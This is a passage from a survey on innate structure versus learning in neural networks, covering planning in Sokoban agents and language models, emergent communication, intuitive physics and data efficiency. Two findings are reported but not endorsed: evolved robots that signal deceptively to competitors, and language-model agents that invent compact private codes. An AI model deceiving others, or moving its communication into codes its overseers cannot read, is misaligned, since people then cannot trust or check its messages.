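The second bias was **stability**. When a network predicts exact coordinates and then uses its own predictions as input, small errors build up, and the simulated planet may crash into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, predicting coordinates worked better than predicting tokens, regardless of the amount of training data.

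These changes gave accurate orbits, but the network still worked more like Kepler's model than Newton's. The third bias, **temporal locality**, changed that by limiting how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's physics, a planet's current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one if the time between them is short. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to test what the network represented when given 2 or 100 past positions. A score of 1 means the probe could read the quantity perfectly.

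| What the probe looked for | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long stretch of the path seemed to fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve, while one given a short stretch calculated the force. The longer input gave more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's solution, the ellipse.

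The short-view result is partly a consequence of the task. If a planet moved in a straight line, its next position could be predicted from its last two. The force roughly accounts for the difference between that prediction and the planet's actual next position, so a network given only two positions can hardly predict well without representing the force. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standards, this makes the representation less clearly emergent. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler set-up, with one planet and a fixed sun. And a linear probe can't show whether the network would apply the force to a new problem, which is what Vafa and colleagues had asked.

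Two of the three biases are inherited structure, because engineers fixed the form of the input and how much of it the network could use at once before training began. The noise is a change to the training data, so it's closer to better training than to innate structure. None of the three contains the law of gravity, and all of them could help with many other physical systems. They count against the idea that size and data are always enough, but they don't show that a network needs built-in knowledge of forces.

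Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. The same restriction would ruin a language model, which has to use words from much earlier in a text. Someone investigating an unknown law would have to find the right restriction by trial and error, or by having a good idea of what the law was like.

### Intuitive physics from video

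Spelke attributes infants' expectations about objects to core knowledge. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested whether a general video model could learn the same expectations.

The model V-JEPA is trained on videos with large parts missing. It predicts an abstract description of each missing part rather than every pixel, and another part of the system learns to produce the descriptions it has to predict. Nothing in the network is specific to objects.

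The test copied the "violation of expectation" method used with infants. The researchers showed the model pairs of similar videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as an object passing behind a screen and never reappearing. They measured surprise as the difference between what the model predicted and what came next. An answer counted as correct if the impossible video produced more surprise, so guessing would be right half the time.

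V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes, but 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. It was good at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape, but weaker on interactions between objects, such as collisions.

Untrained control networks scored near chance, so the architecture did not supply the ability. Models that predicted pixels and language models that accepted video also did poorly, so large amounts of training were not enough either. The engineers' choice to have the model predict an abstract description seems to have been important.

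A version of the model trained on only 128 hours of unique footage still scored over 70% on IntPhys. By Byrnes's estimate, a three-month-old has been awake for almost nine times as long. But the model was trained on the same footage repeatedly, and the people who filmed it had usually kept the interesting objects in view. The ability did not depend on enormous size, since a smaller model with 115 million weights scored over 85%.

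IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta researchers released later in 2025, used more varied and realistic scenes to check whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and remain solid. Most models scored close to 50%, while people were almost always right. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the first test had therefore made these models' grasp of objects look more general than it was.

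For core knowledge, the 98% score matters mainly because it shows that a network can learn to expect hidden objects to persist without a built-in concept of an object. This makes it more plausible that infants could learn the same expectation in their first months. It doesn't show that they do, since testing a model already trained on 128 hours of video can't establish whether newborns need visual experience to form that expectation.

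## Do trained networks plan?

A network with a world model could plan by using its predictions to choose its next action, but a network can also seem to plan without doing this. Suppose training over millions of games has strengthened a habit of moving the corner box first, because games that began that way usually ended well. The habit serves a later goal, but the network doesn't have to represent that goal when it acts. To tell a plan from a habit, researchers have to find a representation of the future and show that the present action depends on it.

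Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning in language models. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that fit it, which they call backward planning. This planning is *latent* because it happens inside the network without appearing in its output. Their network that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 does not meet the conditions, because it would still count 8, 10, 12 if someone erased every trace of the 12 from its activity.

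### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

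The agent uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers with memory and runs all of them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. The agent learned from rewards alone, without AlphaZero's built-in rules, MuZero's built-in search procedure, or a separate part for simulating the game. Guez and colleagues had found that such agents solve more levels if they have extra time before the first move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

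Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in three steps:

1. They trained linear probes to read two facts about each square from the network's activity: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, so they were not solving the puzzle themselves.
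2. They drew the answers for all the squares as arrows and watched them change. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.
3. They altered the plan. In specially built levels with a short route and a long one, they changed the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go.

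The third step changed the agent's behavior, which it should not have done if the arrows were only a by-product. Changes to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of similar size. Changes to the first layer made it push a box the long way in only 56.2%.

The plans seemed to grow in several places at once. Some arrows extended forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets, much like a parallel bidirectional search. In some levels the network first represented a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Nobody programmed this method, and it differs from the forward search that engineers usually build into game-playing systems.

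Planning also developed gradually. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plan, the more additional levels that copy solved when it was given extra time to compute.

### Thinking time and pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own network of this design, with only 1.29 million weights. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

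They also tested the plan on difficult ordinary levels, where a change to it can conflict with the rest of the puzzle. Changing the planned direction of a box push changed the actual push 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. The agent's planned steps had much less influence, so the plan seems to be mainly about boxes.

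Giving the network six extra thinking steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Without them, it tended to push the first box too early in levels where that push could block the solution.

The network also learned a way to gain time. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, even though it lost points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan was worse than usual when a loop began, and that it improved about 60% faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. The researchers also trained versions that could stand still and lose fewer points, and these stood still instead of taking many of the looping steps.

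The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think it evaluates plans, because they saw it abandon bad routes for better ones. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for generating several plans, estimating the value of each and picking the best. They could not find values for alternative plans in the network's activity, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. It may instead keep one plan and repair it. That would still be planning, because the steps it represents determine its moves. But Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires an agent to evaluate its plans, and they support that part with examples rather than an intervention.

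### What the architecture contributed

The network's wiring suited Sokoban, though it contained no rules of the game and no search method. Its layers are convolutional, so they keep a separate patch of activity for each square, apply the same weights everywhere and pass information between neighbouring squares. This fits the game well because a Sokoban plan is a chain of steps from one square to the next. The layout also helped the network cope with larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its fixed-size output stage with probes, and it then solved a 13×17 level after training only on 10×10 levels (including the outer walls).

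To see what the memory and repeated ticks added, they trained a ResNet, a convolutional network that has neither and works out its response to each board from scratch.

| | Recurrent network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.29 million | 3.07 million |
| Medium levels solved after 100 million training steps | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| Medium levels solved after 2 billion training steps | 76.6% | 59.4% |
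| Future box moves readable from its activity | Yes | Yes |
| Plan improves from one step to the next | Yes | No |
| Walks in loops to gain thinking time | Yes | No |

A probe on the ResNet predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The ResNet built its plan through successive layers, but had to start again after every move. So a network without memory can form a long plan, but it can't keep improving that plan from one move to the next. Memory and repetition also seem to make learning much faster, since the ResNet took a billion training steps to reach 50% and the recurrent network reached about the same level after 100 million. The two networks differ in other ways, so recurrence may not explain the whole gap.

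These results count against the claim that structure specific to planning must exist before learning. Training by reward produced the plans, while the architecture gave the network a useful bias towards grids and, in the recurrent case, time to compute. But both networks were suited to the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

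### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Pretraining scores a language model on one token at a time, so it never rewards a plan directly, but a plan can still help the model predict later tokens. In a rhyming couplet, for example, a model could write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that ends with it.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

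In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both features and added one for "green". This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen note that the words before the rhyme changed to fit it, so the model met the backward condition too.

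Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Their tool may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

### Does planning appear with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Their simplest task was to choose "a" or "an" before a word the model had not yet written, such as "accountant". All five models usually got "a" right, but the two smallest never chose "an". Performance improved with size, and only the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

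In a similar task about how many dogs remained, the smaller models could work out that the answer was one but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so not every failure came from being unable to find the answer.

The researchers checked for a plan by switching off the features for the planned word in cases where a model had succeeded. This made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, making the same features five times stronger often corrected it, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. These models therefore had some of the machinery but didn't use it reliably. The changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models tend to choose by default. The researchers had less success with a Spanish task that required choosing between "el" and "la".

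Couplets were harder, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then intervened at the end of the first line, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

If the model were planning backward, the rest of the second line should also have become a better lead-in to the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and from the altered one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often with both. The models mostly seemed to write the line first and retrieve the rhyming sound from the previous line as they neared the end. They did show signs of planning a few words ahead, as when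 a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

#### Information that the model does not use

Larger models may carry more information about upcoming text without using it to plan. *Where's the Plan?* tested this in 14 models from three families. Linear probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, their accuracy advantage over probes at the next token rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion.

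The researchers then ran each model on pairs of poems with different rhymes and copied its internal activity from one to the other. For example, they replaced the activity at "fright" with the activity at "fear" from a matching line, and the model ended the couplet with "appear". The table gives the share of second lines that used the other poem's rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at one position.

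| Model | Copied at the rhyme word in line one | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the information at the line break. In that model, five attention heads (components that move information between positions) carried most of the rhyme signal from the last word to the line break. The other models had similar information there, but it barely affected the rhyme. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Gemma model has 27 billion weights and one of the others has 70 billion. The experiment used only five pairs of poems. It measured the rhyme but not whether the words before it had changed to suit it, so even the Gemma result establishes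 forward planning at most.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that the distance ahead also depends on the task. They compressed stretches of a model's activity into codes and measured how much a code from before the answer revealed about a later one:

*I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))]*

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs. The result is 0 if the codes are unrelated. When a task required looking further ahead, the early activity contained information about more distant tokens. The models also kept information about correct answers that they did not give. A planner that compares options would do this, but the measure detects only association, so it can't show that the information affected the output.

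#### Small models

Jacopin looked for rhyme planning in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and did not find it. When he added a feature for a new rhyme at the line break, it strongly affected the next word, but the effect then faded. In one model, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it.

Jacopin found his features with a method that favours words the model is about to write, so he could have missed a more abstract plan. He therefore also replaced all of one model's activity at the line break with its activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin concludes only that he did not recover a plan at this scale, and he does not claim to have refuted the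 finding about Claude.

#### Size and the pressure to plan

Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models plan more. But the Sokoban network planned dozens of moves ahead, while the largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen studied, with about ten thousand times as many weights, rarely planned more than a few words ahead. The comparison is rough, because the Sokoban network had to learn only one game and the Qwen-3 model had to learn from all kinds of writing. Still, it makes it unlikely that networks start planning simply because they reach a certain size.

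Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan only after it has used up easier ways to reduce its loss. Pretraining may also weaken the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model makes its next prediction from the correct text. A Sokoban agent that pushes a box into the wrong corner has to continue from that position. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when language models are trained with rewards for their own output. Comparing the same model before and after such training would test this.

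### Long research tasks

The language models in these experiments are far less capable than the best current ones, which complete long tasks that appear to need planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks the company's agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

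An agent that finishes several hours of work has put many steps in a workable order, but we can't tell from completion rates how it did so. It might have represented later steps internally before it began, which would be latent planning. It might have planned by writing out a list and then followed it. Or it might have repeatedly run some code, read the error message and fixed the problem, with little foresight. The success rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and these jobs may call for different mixtures of the three. An experimenter could start by changing a later item on a written list partway through a task and checking whether the agent prepares for the new step.

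## Does language arise between networks without selection on it?

The language models that planned rhymes had learned English from text that people wrote, so they are poor evidence about how a language could begin. To study this, researchers take networks with no shared system of signals and give them a task they can do only by communicating. Training rewards success at the task, but success doesn't establish whether the networks have also developed anything like grammar.

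### The signalling game

Most of these experiments use a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how signals could acquire meanings when people had no earlier language in which to agree on them. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, used this version:

1. The speaker receives an object with four attributes, each with four possible values, so there are 256 objects.
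2. It produces a message of up to ten symbols from an alphabet of 20.
3. The listener receives the message but not the object, and gives a probability to every value of every attribute.
4. Gradient descent changes the listener so that it gives the correct values higher probabilities. The speaker earns more reward the better the listener does.

In another common version, the listener picks the object from a set of candidates, and both networks get a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest form of training, the speaker's loss is then

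*−R·log π(m)*

where R is the reward and π(m) is the probability with which the speaker chose message m. After a success, training makes that message more likely for that object. After a failure, R is 0 and the speaker stays as it was.

The symbols start with no meaning, and nobody tells the networks how to use them. The listener has no other information about which object is the target, so a pair that does better than chance must be communicating, by the standards of both positive signalling and positive listening.

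Training is selection in the broad sense, and here it selects for successful communication but doesn't favour any particular kind of code. A speaker that uses an unrelated message for every object can get as much reward as one that uses separate words for colours and shapes.

### Measuring structure

Researchers usually measure whether a code is compositional by its topographic similarity, which is the correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the distance between their meanings and the distance between their messages. The distance between two meanings is the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between two messages is the fewest symbols one would have to change, add or delete to turn one into the other.

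Suppose there are two colours and two shapes. We can write a red circle as 00, a red square as 01, a blue circle as 10 and a blue square as 11. Code A is 00→aa, 01→ab, 10→ba, 11→bb. Code B swaps the last two messages, so 10→bb and 11→ba.

| Pair of objects | Distance between meanings | Distance in code A | Distance in code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
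| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In code A, the distances match exactly and the correlation is 1. In code B it is −0.5, although both codes identify every object.

There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to these four objects. Eight score 1 and 16 score −0.5, so a pair that settled on a code at random would look perfectly compositional one time in three. With 256 objects and long messages, a random code would almost never look perfectly compositional.

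The measure is crude. Code B scores no better than any other imperfect code for these objects, even though its first letter still gives the colour and only the second letter depends on its neighbour. A speaker with two very different words for "red" will also get a lower score, even if it combines its words in a perfectly regular way.

### Success without structure

Networks often succeed at the game with codes that are very unlike human language. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes an experiment in which two networks learned to communicate which of two photographs was the target. The photographs showed about 500 kinds of object, so the symbols might have been words for dogs or cars. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni then replaced the photographs with random visual noise, and the networks did nearly as well. The networks probably used their symbols to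 compare shallow properties of the two images, such as brightness, and two symbols could be enough for that.

Satwik Kottur and colleagues got networks to use a separate symbol for each attribute value only after greatly limiting the number of symbols and removing one network's memory. Networks also tend to give the most frequent objects the longest messages, which is the reverse of what people do. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) attributes this to long messages being easier to tell apart and carrying no penalty for the speaker. When researchers penalised length and trained listeners to guess early, the human pattern appeared.

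A compositional code lets a listener that knows the words for "red" and "square" understand "red square" the first time. But in a 2020 experiment that Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) discuss in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, networks with non-compositional codes also dealt well with objects they had never seen. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, found much the same with photographs. The correlation between topographic similarity and accuracy on new images was 0.09 for one large collection and 0.08 for another, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

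Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith later reanalysed the 2020 setting and argued that synonyms had hidden the structure. When they allowed for this variation, they found that compositional structure emerged reliably and helped with new objects. Galke and Raviv conclude that networks and people probably never differed on this point. That goes too far as a general claim, because a 2024 study with a different game and measure found a code with no structure.

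### Do larger groups help?

Larger communities tend to have languages with more regular grammar, and Limor Raviv and colleagues found the same pattern in groups that invented languages in the laboratory. People find it hard to remember a different way of speaking for every partner, so a large group has a reason to settle on a systematic language.

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether size has this effect on networks. Each listener had to pick one photograph out of 1,024, and each speaker was paired with many listeners. The table shows accuracy on new photographs.

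| Group | Faces | Varied objects |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with copying | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Size alone made no consistent difference. In the last row, the researchers regularly took a sample of speakers, found the one with the best recent accuracy and trained the others to reproduce its messages. This is close to selection in the narrow sense, since codes vary and the successful ones are copied. This training helped in both cases, though not enough to beat the best single pair on varied objects.

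Rita and colleagues also found no benefit from larger populations when all the networks learned at the same speed. They then gave each network its own random chance of being updated after a game, so that some learned faster than others. In these mixed groups, larger populations developed more stable and more structured codes. The results depended on how fast the speaker learned relative to the listener, not on either one's absolute speed. According to Galke and Raviv, speakers had to learn much faster than listeners, and even then the networks only partly reproduced the effect of population size seen in people.

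Most of these networks also differ from people in that they only speak or only listen. In *Revisiting populations in multiagent communication*, Michel and colleagues (2023) tied each speaker to one listener to form a single agent, and larger groups then did produce more compositional codes.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, went further by making every agent both speak and listen with the same internal representations. No agent had access to another's internal activity, and each learned after every interaction. The speaker sent one symbol out of a possible 100, and the listener had to pick out one of ten faces. Listeners also practised producing the symbol they had just heard. These are the results for ten agents after two million interactions:

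| Agents | Success | Chance that two agents use the same symbol for a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating roles, with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Alternating roles, no imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Fixed roles | 88.5% | 13.8% |

With fixed roles, the speakers developed separate codes and the listeners learned them all. A network can easily memorise several codes, so the group does not need to agree on one. Adding imitation to the fixed-role group raised agreement only to 18.9%. But an agent that will soon have to speak benefits from reusing the messages that worked when it was the listener.

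On another set of images, agreement stayed at 91% to 92% in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, though success fell from 99.0% to 95.9%. Codes with more agreement were also easier to learn. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions on average when the group had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strongest. The experiment concerns only shared vocabulary, because each message was a single symbol and so couldn't have parts.

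### Languages that have to be relearned

Ease of learning matters more when a language has to pass repeatedly to new learners. Simon Kirby, a linguist at the University of Edinburgh, has studied this process for many years under the name iterated learning. With neural networks, it works roughly as follows:

1. Train a speaker and a listener on the signalling game.
2. Record a sample of objects with the speaker's messages for them.
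3. Reset the networks' weights and train them on the sample.
4. Let the new pair play the game, then repeat from step 2.

The sample acts as a bottleneck, and rules survive it far better than isolated words do. With three colours, three shapes and three quantities, there are 27 meanings. Suppose each generation hears the messages for 15 of them. If every meaning has its own unrelated word, a given word has a 56% chance of reaching the next generation and a 5% chance of lasting five generations, and learners have to make up the words they don't hear. In a compositional language, the word for "red" appears in nine of the 27 messages, and the chance that a random sample of 15 leaves out all nine is about 1 in 21,000.

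This is selection in the narrow sense, but it acts on the language. Words and rules vary, some pass to new learners more reliably than others, and the copies resemble the originals. The networks don't compete, because the experimenter resets them regardless of how well they performed.

Kirby and colleagues (2015) argued that a language becomes compositional only when it must be both easy to learn and able to distinguish meanings. Galke and colleagues explain why by considering each pressure alone. Under only the first, a language can shrink to a single word for everything, and under only the second, it can have an unrelated word for each meaning. Under both, it needs a few reusable parts that combine into many messages.

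Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, trained networks on the same game with and without iterated learning. They measured structure by compression:

*C = K(Z) / K(Z | W)*

K(Z) is the number of bits needed to describe all the objects, and K(Z | W) is the number needed by someone who already has the messages. K(Z | W) was estimated by training a network to predict objects from messages, adding examples one at a time and summing its errors. The network soon learns a code with simple rules, so the total error is low and C is high.

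Without iterated learning, C was 1, the lowest possible value. Knowing the messages saved nothing, because the relation between messages and objects was entirely arbitrary. The code produced with iterated learning had both a higher C and higher topographic similarity. Galke and Raviv regard periodic resets as the most reliable way to get compositional codes from networks, and note that resetting only some agents, or part of one agent, can be enough.

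Resets may also help agents find better codes. Training doesn't push a network to replace a code that already works, and Galke and Raviv suggest that without relearning, agents get stuck with whatever worked first.

Structure can also arise without turnover between generations. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) point out that people in one of Raviv's experiments developed structured languages without turnover because they had several partners and a growing set of things to describe. The design of the channel can have a similar effect on networks. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), codes were compositional in 54% of runs with two agents, but in all 80 runs when the researchers divided the observations among four. A single sender with as many possible messages as the four combined developed a compositional code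 in only 7 of 20 runs. Giving each agent its own observations and its own part of the message supplies some of the structure in advance, though it doesn't fix what any symbol means.

### Selection on the speakers

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Dario Floreano and colleagues let selection act on the communicators themselves. They simulated colonies of ten robots that searched for food. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see from a distance.

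A network with 30 connections controlled each robot's movement and light. Genes fixed every weight, so the robots learned nothing during their lives. They gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically similar, and whether selection favoured the best colonies or the best individuals. For each condition, they evolved 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations, and repeated this 20 times.

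Useful signalling evolved readily when the robots in a colony were similar and when selection acted on whole colonies. Robots in some populations lit up near food, while those in others lit up near poison. One system was more efficient than the other, but populations that had evolved the less efficient one did not easily switch. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, deceptive signals evolved instead, and colony performance fell.

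Natural selection could therefore produce signals without any learning, but they were not always honest. A robot that leads unrelated competitors to food helps their genes and harms its own. The signalling game avoids this problem because both players receive the same reward. For simple signalling, shared interests seem to matter more than whether evolution or gradient descent produces the signals. We can't learn anything about grammar from the robots, since a light that is either on or off has no parts to combine.

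### Codes that language models invent

Recent experiments use language models with fixed weights in place of the untrained networks. These agents adapt only through the text in their prompts, such as a record of earlier rounds, so neither gradient descent nor evolution acts on them during the game.

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, had pairs of models treat a sick alien. An observer sees the symptoms, a specialist can look up the treatment, and each character they send uses up a second. The patient was an alien because, with human patients, the models fell back on what they already knew about medicine. The models wrote in English when the limit was 2,000 characters, but often invented codes when it was 150 and they could discuss each round afterwards. For example, GPT-5.4 came to write "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six of the alien's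 faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

Pairs with the tight limit generally failed without the discussions, and most runs failed even with them. But the successful codes were more than lists of abbreviations. The researchers worked out the rules of each code and tested combinations that the agents had never used. All three commercial models could produce and decode some of these new combinations, and they rarely put the right parts in the wrong order.

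A newcomer could also learn the codes after seeing messages in use but none of the discussions. Some codes passed on much better than others. With a new observer, the success rate of one GPT-5.4 pair rose from 85% to 97%, while that of one Claude Opus 4.7 pair fell from 94% to 55%. Newcomers sometimes asked what a symbol meant, more often when it was a single unit than when they could work it out from its parts. Llama 3.3, a weaker model that never developed its own code, learned some of those invented by Claude Sonnet 4.6, though with much less success. Selection on languages would need this kind of variation in how well codes pass on, but the experiment covered only one change of agent.

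Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran something closer to iterated learning with Llama 3, starting with random words such as "watopo" for groups of coloured shapes. The vocabulary became more structured when the models used it to communicate. Passing it from one generation of models to the next made it easier to learn but sometimes left too few distinct words, as Kirby's account predicts when learnability outweighs expressiveness.

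All of these agents began with a language. They had learned from human text, which is a product of selection, and they already had words for colours and shapes and knew about abbreviations, codes and grammar. In the experiment with the alien, the agents could agree on their new code in English. These results show that a network with one language can make another, and they may help predict how AI agents will change the way they communicate, but they are weak evidence about whether networks without a language would invent one.

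Even this much prior knowledge doesn't guarantee a compositional code. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small GPT-5.4 model play the signalling game with eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The sender was prompted to give different objects different codes and use them consistently. With 25 possible messages and a private notebook for each model, pairs reached 86.7% accuracy (chance was 25%), but topographic similarity averaged only about 0.1. Most pairs memorised a list of whole messages. In the clearest exception, the sender assigned separate letters to colours, shapes and a size in its notebook, but the receiver still kept a list of whole messages and chose correctly 88% of the time.

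## How much experience learning takes without inherited structure

Many nativists accept that a network can eventually learn to recognise objects or write grammatical English. But they argue that it needs far more experience than an animal or a child ever gets, so living things must inherit something that lets them learn from less. To test this, researchers have tried to train networks on roughly the experience of a newborn animal or a young child.

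### Chicks that had seen one object

Newborn chicks suit controlled-rearing experiments because they can live from hatching in a chamber where the experimenter controls every object they see. Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and kept each one alone in a chamber with display screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees, and the chick imprinted on it. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with the imprinted object.

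The task was hard because changing the viewing angle could alter the image more than changing the object did. The chicks still recognised their object from all 11 new viewpoint ranges.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave artificial networks much the same views. They built copies of the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick with a head-mounted camera around inside them, and recorded 80,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of viewing.

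A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Nothing in its design says which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn that too. The researchers trained it without labels. For the image at time t, the loss was

*−log { [exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) }*

Here z is the network's internal description of an image, sim measures how similar two descriptions are, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. The loss falls when images from the same 300 milliseconds have similar descriptions and other images have different ones. Images that close in time usually show the same object, even if the angle has changed, so the network learns to ignore changes of angle.

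The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart. When the classifier learned from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and was tested on the twelfth, the networks did at least as well as the chicks. That comparison favours the networks, because the classifier had labelled examples of angles that the chicks saw only in the tests. But when the classifier had labels from only one range, its accuracy on the other 11 was still well above chance, and Pandey and colleagues judged it to be on a par with the chicks'.

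Untrained networks did worst, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of training images. Networks with three, six and nine layers improved at nearly the same rate, so the larger ones did not need more data.

The chicks and the networks had the same surroundings but may not have received the same number of images. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a visual system learns from about ten images a second. At that rate, a chick that is awake half the time receives some 430,000 images a day, or three million in its first week. The network was trained on 80,000 images 100 times each, for a total of eight million. By this rough count, the network processed more images than a chick does in its first week, but far fewer different ones.

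The networks had no built-in concept of an object or of space, but their training objective treated successive images as views of the same thing, using a time window chosen to match how long neurons keep firing after an image appears. The researchers also programmed the head movements that produced the varied views, whereas a chick decides for itself where to look. More built-in structure helped. A convolutional network, whose wiring is suited to images, outperformed the transformer by 7.3%.

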